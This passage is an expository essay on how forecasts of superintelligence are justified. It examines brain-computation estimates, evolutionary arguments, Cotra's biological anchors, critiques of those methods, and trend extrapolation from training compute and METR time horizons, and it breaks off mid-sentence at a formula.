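# How philosophers justify forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

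## What a forecast of superintelligence claims and what would justify it

A forecast of superintelligence is a prediction of when machines will think far better than people do. People have predicted dates for machine intelligence since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing expected computers to pass his conversational test 30% of the time by 2000. In the 1960s another mathematician, I. J. Good, wrote about an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design better machines than people can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" instead in his 2014 book of that name. Philosophers and AI researchers have since offered dates, ranges and probability curves for its arrival, while others think nobody is in a position to predict when it will arrive.

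That dispute is partly about evidence. It also arises because two people can both say "superintelligence by 2040" and mean different things, or have reasons that support only part of what they say.

### Two thresholds, one of them movable

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2017) uses this definition and Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it excels in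 only one domain. The definition is still somewhat vague, because it doesn't specify how far a mind must exceed human performance to do so "greatly".

Human-level AI, roughly a system that can do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as people, is harder to define. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected the current definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its authors checked. The definitions differ considerably in how much they require. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be able to do most economically valuable work. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the ability to carry out most human professions at least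 as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues, in a later survey of AI researchers, used the same term for machines that outperform people at every task. Some forecasting models predict when a system will match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but gave "full automation of labour" the same chance only by 2116. Deployment explains some of that gap, since automating labour requires firms to adopt the machines as well as laboratories to build them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects society. A forecast of superintelligence is about when it will first exist, unless its author says otherwise.

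More testing also doesn't settle which definition is right. In 2023, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that they and their critics largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. Uneven abilities make such disagreements harder to resolve. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to human level or a long way off, depending on what the other 20% contain.

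### Four claims in one sentence

Anyone who forecasts superintelligence by 2040 is committed to four claims: superintelligent machines are possible; human-level AI will exist before then; takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, will be complete by then; and the resulting machines will far exceed people.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. The two measures can give different results if AI improves quickly inside a laboratory before it affects the economy. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI, and each gain makes the next one easier or quicker.

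Reasons for one of the four claims do not necessarily support the others, and several well-known exchanges concern this point. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to systems somewhat more intelligent than us, and then to systems far more intelligent. Replying to his critics, Chalmers (2012) predicted this outcome "within centuries", unless certain conditions prevent it. One can accept this argument without having a view on whether superintelligence will arrive by 2040. Prinz (2013) took Chalmers's time frame to mean that superintelligence may be likely but will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now living.

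People who agree that human-level AI is coming can still disagree about takeoff, meaning how quickly it would become superintelligent. The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *When Is “Soon”?* that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, agreed that machine intelligence was coming and would matter a great deal, but disagreed about whether a single machine in a basement might grow powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction about recent forecasts, since AGI could arrive within a few years and still improve only gradually afterwards. They also describe a view on which a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates AI research and superintelligent AI, because hardware, data or missing theory would hold progress back.

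Sotala is unusually explicit about which parts he argues for. He asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how easily, in time and resources, it could acquire superhuman capability. Neither question concerns when human-level AI will arrive. For that, his opening paragraph cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, reporting an expert consensus that it would take several decades, if not more. His estimate of the date therefore rests on the survey rather than on his own argument.

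Some writers dispute the claim about the size of the final gap. They argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much past a certain point, since looking further ahead takes exponentially more resources. Someone could hold this view and still expect human-level AI by 2035. Sotala replies that limits on prediction do not show that humans are anywhere near them. This reply leaves a large gap possible, but it does not show that anyone will build a superintelligence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, a 2025 paper, similarly defines AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence as separate levels but notes that distinguishing them does not establish an inevitable path through them.

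### How much the conclusion asserts

Conclusions about superintelligence also differ in strength. Sotala concludes that the development of significant real-world capabilities in a relatively brief time "cannot be ruled out". To justify this, he has to show that the known obstacles are not enough to exclude it. The conclusion is compatible with a probability of 2% or 60%, so no one can derive a forecast from it.

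The claim that superintelligence is more likely than not needs more justification. Its defender must weigh the ways superintelligence could happen against the ways it could fail to, and must also give a date, because an even chance by 2040 is a much stronger claim than an even chance eventually. The forecast may also be conditional, as Chalmers's is, since his conclusion holds only if no defeater stops the process. Suppose someone is 90% confident of superintelligence this century if no defeater stops it, and thinks a defeater is as likely as not. Her unconditional probability is then 45%, which is less than even, although she finds the argument almost completely persuasive.

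The hardest conclusion to justify is a probability for each year. A median fixes only one point in that distribution. Two forecasters may share a median of 2047 while one gives 2030 a 3% chance and the other gives it 25%. To fill in the rest, a forecaster needs an explanation of why superintelligence is more likely to arrive in some years than in others, such as a growth rate or a model of the remaining work.

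Weak conclusions can still justify action. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing how probable they are. This is a good reason to prepare for superintelligence, but it doesn't support a forecast that it will arrive in any particular year.

An invented example shows how the pieces combine. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance of existing by the end of 2035. Suppose she also thinks that, if it does exist by then, superintelligence has a 50% chance of following within five years of its arrival. Then:

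P(superintelligence by the end of 2040) ≥ 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

The result is "at least" 30% because the multiplication leaves out other ways superintelligence could arrive before 2041. For example, human-level AI might arrive in 2037 and lead to superintelligence two years later, or arrive in 2030 and take eight years to do so.

The 50% has to be the probability of a quick takeoff given arrival by 2035. If it is her opinion about takeoffs in general, the chance that both things happen could be anywhere from 10% (0.60 + 0.50 − 1) to 50%. It would be near 10% if quick takeoffs mostly followed late arrivals, perhaps because more spare computing power would exist by then.

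The two numbers must also share a definition of human-level AI, which is easy to overlook when they come from different authors. A low bar, such as doing most professions as well as a typical human, would be reached sooner than a high bar, such as doing every task, but would leave more progress to be made before superintelligence. A forecaster who combines an early date from a survey that used the low bar with a short takeoff from an argument that assumes the high one gets a forecast that neither source supports and that errs on the early side.

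### What earns a credence

The 60% in the example is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Relevant evidence would justify it if the forecaster turned that evidence into a probability using a method with a known track record.

Evidence supports a claim if we would be less likely to see that evidence if the claim were false. By that test, measured progress in AI capabilities may tell us something about when human-level AI will arrive, but much less about whether later systems will far surpass people. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call empirical evidence the gold standard for separating true predictions from false ones, and say that the field mostly lacks it. The AI being predicted does not exist and nobody has detailed plans for it, so researchers have little chance to test their predictions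 and correct them. The paper recommends tying long-range predictions to something that can be checked in the near term. Proposals to build AI by scanning and simulating a brain do comparatively well by this standard, because they imply intermediate results that researchers can check.

The usual measure of a forecaster's record is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts that have come due, but superintelligence is a single event that has not occurred, and a credence of 30% for 2040 is consistent with either outcome. We can only check forecasters' performance on other questions. Metaculus, a site that pools the predictions of many users, has a good record on the questions it has resolved, but Sarma and colleagues warn against generalizing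 from that record. Skill at judging whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named test within two years may not extend to a vaguely specified event decades away.

Forecasters use two methods, the inside view and the outside view. With the inside view, they reason from the causes at work in the case, such as what present systems cannot do, who is working on the problem, and how fast they are progressing. With the outside view, they look at how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out and expect this one to go the same way. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some domains, but they add that people seldom justify their choice of reference class.

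Two writers who took the outside view of AI reached nearly opposite expectations because they placed it in different classes. In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of the field, grouped the AI work of his day with earlier AI work, where he saw first successes, then lofty claims, then unexpected difficulty and disappointment. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil grouped AI with transistor counts, disk sizes and other quantities in computing that had grown exponentially, and inferred that AI would grow that way too. The outside view itself gave them no way to decide which class AI belonged in.

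### Sorting predictions by type and method

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, proposed four types of AI prediction and used them to classify a database of past predictions. Later work on AI forecasting has often started from this classification. They count as a prediction anything that constrains what we expect of the future. Timelines and outcome predictions are claims about when AI will reach some milestone, such as Turing's. Scenarios are conditional claims, for example that if someone builds human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Plans are claims that a course of action would succeed if someone took it, for example that scanning a brain and simulating the scan would produce AI. Issues and metastatements cover problems facing some or all approaches, claims that AI is impossible, and general claims about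 the field.

The forecast "superintelligence by 2040" combines these types. Its claim about when human-level AI will arrive is a timeline, its claim about takeoff is a scenario, and its claim that superintelligence is possible is a metastatement.

The six methods by which people arrive at predictions matter more for justification:

1. A causal model derives the outcome from the factors that produce it. The researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff is a later example: it computes speeds from how far AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how much more efficient training becomes.
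2. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining it. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is the standard case.
3. The outside view projects from a reference class, as Kurzweil did with the growth curves of computing.
4. A philosophical argument works from general principles. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself, one that Gödel's theorem guarantees for any consistent formal system containing arithmetic.
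5. Expert authority relies on the judgement of people who know the field. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth summer project, and expected a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction from ten people in two months. Their standing was the main reason to believe them.
6. Non-expert authority relies on the judgement of people outside the field, or of experts who have strayed from their own. Armstrong and colleagues put Dreyfus here, since nothing in his background suggested familiarity with AI, although he argued from philosophy and past cases as well.

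The labels show where to look for the weak step in a prediction, but they do not rank predictions by accuracy. A philosophical argument may support a weaker conclusion than its author wants. For example, Armstrong and Sotala reduce Lucas's conclusion to the testable claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it. When a prediction rests on expert authority, there may be no written step to inspect, and its justification then depends entirely on whether the expert's judgement deserves trust on this kind of question.

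Most forecasts combine methods, and this can hide the step that the conclusion depends on most. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who says that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain level of performance, and who then uses Moore's law to find the year. Only the hardware half of this forecast is an extrapolation from good data, though the whole forecast looks like one. We have only the expert's word that this level of performance would be enough for AI.

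## Estimates from the brain, evolution and computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known forecast that takes its date from computer hardware, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998). *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) extends the argument to superintelligence, and Bostrom added four postscripts to it over the following decade. The argument has three premises:

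1. The human brain does work equivalent to a certain number of computer operations a second.
2. Computers will perform that many operations a second by a certain year.
3. Soon after they do, programmers will have software that makes the machines about as capable as people.

The first two premises give a date for the hardware, and the third turns it into a date for human-level AI. Forecasting superintelligence requires a further premise about takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom expected the takeoff to be short, because AI systems would help to build better AI systems, and faster chips would speed up existing minds.

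### How much computing a brain does

Moravec started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. A human retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. The vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take:

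1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina does. It also allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, but nobody had such programs for most of the brain.

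Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec attributed to a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. In a 2013 post on forecasting AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that a program called Deep Junior played at the same level in 2003 with a hundredth of Deep Blue's computing power. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov would have been using only a three-thousandth of his brainpower, and the method gives no reason to prefer one fraction to the other.

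Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could be far lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to produce a signal detectable above the noise.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith surveyed the question in much more detail in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He compared four methods:

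- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to reproduce what neurons and synapses do. It mostly gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method uses physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.
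- The communication method starts from how much information neurons can send one another.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which he said may be very hard to create.

### From operations to dates

If computing power doubles at a steady rate, the wait for enough of it is:

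years = doubling time × log₂(computing power needed ÷ computing power available)

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take about 6 doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷ about 16. Bostrom allowed for a doubling time of 12 or 18 months and estimated that computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives dates within two years of his.

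Moravec based his forecast on the price of computers. He argued that a laboratory would not tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so human-like machines would have to wait until a sufficiently powerful computer cost about $1,000. He expected computers to reach that price before 2030.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, large errors in the brain estimate have small effects on the date. A thousandfold gap takes almost exactly 10 doublings to close, or 15 years at 18 months each. If matching the brain takes ten times more computing power than expected, that adds 3.3 doublings, or 5 years. Bostrom made the same point about his upper bound, where a tenfold error would add three to five years.

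The forecast could still be badly wrong, because the estimate of the brain's computing power could be off by much more than a factor of ten. The range from Carlsmith's mechanistic method alone spans a factor of 10,000, which shifts the forecast by 20 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. In his third postscript, from 2005, Bostrom considered the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate neurons in much finer detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If human-level AI needed that much detail, it would arrive 26 years later than Moravec's figure implies.

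The doubling time matters too. Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, although he saw no particular reason for it to stop then. (Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies the opposite, that the doubling time itself will keep shrinking.)

The software premise is a bigger problem. Human-level AI needs both hardware and software, so it cannot arrive before the later of the two. Suppose the hardware will arrive in 2010, give or take five years, but the software could arrive in 2012 or 2090. Knowing the hardware date this precisely barely narrows down when AI will arrive. Averaging more brain estimates doesn't help, because the main uncertainty is about the software.

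### When the software arrives

Moravec's evidence for the third premise was the history of his own field. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognize speech and steer cars across the country. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), a chapter of his book from the same period, concludes more generally that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive.

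This history is good evidence that slow computers had held AI back, but it doesn't show that speed was the only thing missing. MIRI notes that the writer Vernor Vinge, who had based a 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence on hardware trends, conceded ten years later that the hardware might arrive without the software. Better algorithms can also matter more than faster chips. Computers solved one production-planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

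It is hard to predict when that kind of progress will happen. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert guessed that everyone in his audience would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that none of them would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental. Mathematicians found the second proof within about a decade, but the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven.

Bostrom expected the software soon because evidence suggested that the brain relies on a few general learning rules rather than a vast inborn design. The cortex looks much the same from region to region, and parts of it can take over one another's work. When experimenters routed visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. If the brain does rely on a few general rules, engineers would need to discover only those rules and a suitable starting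 structure. Bostrom estimated that neuroscience would find them in about fifteen years, by 2012, and called this "a wild guess".

Bostrom was right to be wary of the number. In the same passage he doubted backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, because it worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Engineers later used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections, without first learning how the brain learns. His broader bet on general learning methods turned out well, but nobody could have used his account to predict when they would succeed.

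The hardware forecasts were much more accurate. In 2005, within Bostrom's forecast window of 2004 to 2008, IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec's forecast for home computers was also fairly accurate. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second. But when Bostrom recorded the 2005 milestone, he added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

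In the original abstract, Bostrom promised to make the case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century". In his last postscript, from 2008, he explained that he had meant only the case in favour, and that all things considered he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below 50%. The paper should therefore not be read as a forecast that superintelligence would probably arrive by then.

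### Evolution as a precedent

Moravec had another reason for confidence. In 1976 he compared AI to flight, where birds, bats and insects had shown that flying was possible long before people managed it. Natural selection likewise produced intelligence without understanding or foresight, so engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers used a version of this argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set it out in steps:

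1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The third step needs support from outside biology, such as a record of engineers solving similar problems. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since she would expect them to succeed even at things that are very hard to evolve.

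The second step faces a less obvious objection, based on an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, any being who asks how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did. We could not have observed a failure, so evolution's success here may not tell us how likely it was to succeed.

Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main answers with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

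According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers you belong to. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads but had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. That makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you learn your room number, and learning it makes the two equally likely again.

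The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under self-sampling, with intelligent beings as the set, our existence fits easy and hard evolution equally well, so the objection stands. Under self-indication, the easy hypothesis gains a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ because it implies that many more observers like us exist, and no realistic biological evidence could outweigh that. Some people will accept this result, but I would not base a forecast on it. It settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, and the same assumption makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist if we give that any chance to begin with.

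Even under self-sampling, other species provide some evidence. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence and whatever it requires arose once, in our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved considerable intelligence on branches separate from ours. These cases make it less likely that such abilities depended on a rare accident in our ancestry.

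The evidence is limited, because that common ancestor already had a nervous system, which could have been the lucky step. Octopus brains may also work in ways that could never scale up to human-level thinking. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary record should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

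To get a date from this argument for feasibility, Shulman and Bostrom considered a version in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. They estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons exist in the world's animals at any time, most of them in insects, and calculated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of that activity in one year. Their answer was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. (Multiplying their stated inputs gives about 10³⁴ for the lower end, which would make the task harder.) The fastest computer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, it would take about a century to reach even 10³¹.

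Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste because they would not have to reinvent cell chemistry or immune systems and could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate how much this would reduce the computation needed, and said it might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude takes 6.7 years, the difference between 5 and 25 is 134 years.

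### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined the brain and evolution comparisons in a 2020 draft report. She estimated when someone would be able to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is a different milestone from superintelligence, though it would probably require a system about as capable as a person.

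Moravec and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Training a modern AI system takes far more computation than using it to answer a single question, so Cotra later estimated the total number of operations needed for training. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the method as estimating how much computation the brain does, estimating how much is needed to train a neural network of similar power with present methods, and adjusting for better algorithms. Forecasts of chip prices and spending turn the result into dates.

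Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a network, so Cotra estimated it using several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, it comes to 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past.

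She gave most weight to anchors between these two. For these, she assumed a network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated from experience with existing networks how much training it would need. The estimate depends heavily on how long the system must act before it can tell whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might wait years for any.

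Cotra weighted each anchor and added the results to produce a probability distribution. She thought there was about an even chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough with the methods of 2020. She expected chips to get cheaper, algorithms to improve and companies to spend more, which gave a median date of about 2050.

The selection effect also means that the evolution anchor may not be an upper limit, though people often treat it as one because they assume that repeating evolution's work would be enough. If intelligence evolved here by extraordinary luck, repeating that work once would probably fail, and the computation required could be far above 10⁴¹ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom made the same point earlier about reruns of evolution.

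In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. She did so partly because she had changed the target. She now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough, and that training with quick feedback was more likely to produce it. Part of the ten-year shift therefore came from a less demanding target and would have occurred even if AI had made no progress.

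### Does comparing brains and computers make sense?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach, including Cotra's version. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. In his view, the first is easy to graph, but we cannot graph the second and know almost nothing about the third. He argued that the brain shows how much computing power evolution's design uses, but engineers will use a different design.

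Yudkowsky compared computation to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because we know less about how either one turns computation into intelligence.

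Giving a range rather than a single figure doesn't solve this problem. If a quantity has little to do with the date, a wide distribution centred on it is still centred in the wrong place. Yudkowsky also doubted Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation required every two or three years. He argued that if this had been true in the past, researchers could have matched a modern Go program with the ideas of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times its computing power.

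Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy replying that he could not call the estimate uninformative and also say it was predictably too high. An estimate that is reliably too high is an upper limit, which is informative. Yudkowsky conceded that this objection had some merit and split his claim in two. He held that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and he believed, for other reasons, that Cotra's dates were too late.

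Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on evolution, replied to Yudkowsky that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Much software progress has also come from finding methods that can use bigger machines. A forecaster who has to extrapolate from inputs should therefore focus most on computing power.

Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess in the same discussion. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending less than a thousandth as much. That makes hardware look more important, but if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software looks more important, because the old programs hardly improve with more computing power. Mark Xu, another researcher in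 the discussion, suggested that each algorithm makes good use of extra computing power up to some limit, and that new algorithms mainly raise the limit.

Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. Yudkowsky's essay portrays Moravec as predicting in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, and Yudkowsky treats the failure of that prediction as a lesson for Moravec's successors. In the passage Christiano quoted, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough for a human-like machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to be powerful enough by 2030. Both predictions are about hardware, and the 2030 date has not passed yet.

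I think Shulman's reply answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. If AI progress has followed computing power, then growth in computing power is good evidence that AI will keep improving. But it doesn't show how much computing power human-level AI needs, which the biological comparisons are supposed to estimate. Yudkowsky's objection to using the brain to estimate this still stands.

### The anchors and actual training runs

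*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's later essay on Cotra's report, puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10²³ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. More recent training runs may be larger, but companies rarely publish the figures.

| Training run or anchor | Total operations |
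|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10²³ |
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's even chance, with 2020 methods | 10³⁵ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, but GPT-4 did not transform the world in the way Cotra meant. That amount of computation was therefore not enough with the methods of 2023. A better method might still need less, since children learn from far less data than language models do.

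The gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's even-chance figure is a factor of 10¹², or about 40 doublings. Closing it in the 30 years to a median date of 2050 requires a doubling every nine months on average. Over a gap this long, the growth rate matters much more than the brain estimate. At nine months per doubling, a tenfold error in the computation required would move the date by only two and a half years, while doubling every six months would make it ten years earlier.

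Growth was faster than that. The computation used in training runs grew about 5,000-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, which is 12 doublings in five years. Epoch AI has also estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, which would add 7 or 8 doublings over the same period. On these figures, the field covered about half of the 40 doublings by 2025 and would cover the rest by about 2030 if both trends continued. The algorithm estimate is less certain, because it measures how well models predict text and may not apply to the abilities that transformative AI would need.

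Faster growth helps explain why opinion of the report changed. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), reading Alexander's later essay, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but finds a date around the 2050s no longer plausible. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes her conclusion as twenty years too late. Transformative AI has not arrived, so this verdict can only compare her forecast with newer ones. The training runs show that she underestimated how quickly the field would approach 10³⁵ operations, but we won't know whether 10³⁵ is the right target until someone builds transformative AI or passes that figure without it.

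## Extrapolating measured progress in AI

A forecaster can skip the question of how much computation a mind needs and look instead at what AI systems can already do. She measures some ability year after year, fits a curve to the results, and reads off when the curve will reach a level she has chosen. This takes four premises:

1. The measured quantity tracks the ability she cares about.
2. The curve she fitted is the right one.
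3. A certain value of the quantity marks the arrival of human-level AI or superintelligence.
4. Whatever caused the growth will go on causing it until then.

Extrapolation is induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularity never proves future regularity. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman added a more relevant problem: any set of observations fits many incompatible generalizations. The points on a graph always fit more than one curve, so choosing one requires a reason from outside the graph, usually a view about causes.

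Extrapolation sometimes works very well. In 1989 David Levy asked 43 participants in the world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human champion. As MIRI recounts, one of them picked the right year, 1997, while 28 picked later years, including 11 who said 2010 or after. Chess programs had improved steadily for two decades, and people who simply extrapolated that trend, including Kurzweil, were almost exactly right. But chess programs and human players could be rated on the same numerical scale, so the champion's rating showed the level programs had to reach. In 2013, MIRI knew of no such measure for general AI.

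### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed his law of accelerating returns in 1999 and expanded it in a 2001 essay. He argued that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage produces tools that make the next stage quicker. He applied the law to living things, technology and computing, which he treated as parts of one accelerating process. The best data come from computing. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys has grown exponentially since 1900, through several changes of technology, and Kurzweil argued that the doubling time was shrinking.

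Ray Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In a 2005 book he dated the "Singularity" to 2045, and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

The older part of the curve has much weaker evidence behind it than the computing part. Nobody measured the pace of evolution or early technology, so Kurzweil chose milestones and plotted the gaps between them. Because people remember and record recent events better than distant ones, a list of milestones will tend to get denser towards the present whether or not progress speeds up. The 2045 date also relies on a threshold of computing power, so it needs the same premise about software as Moravec's forecast.

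### Time horizons and the Capabilities Index

Newer extrapolations use measurements of what AI systems do. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the system should succeed with a given reliability. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, though it may need only a few minutes itself.

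Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each AI system about eight times on every task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has this form:

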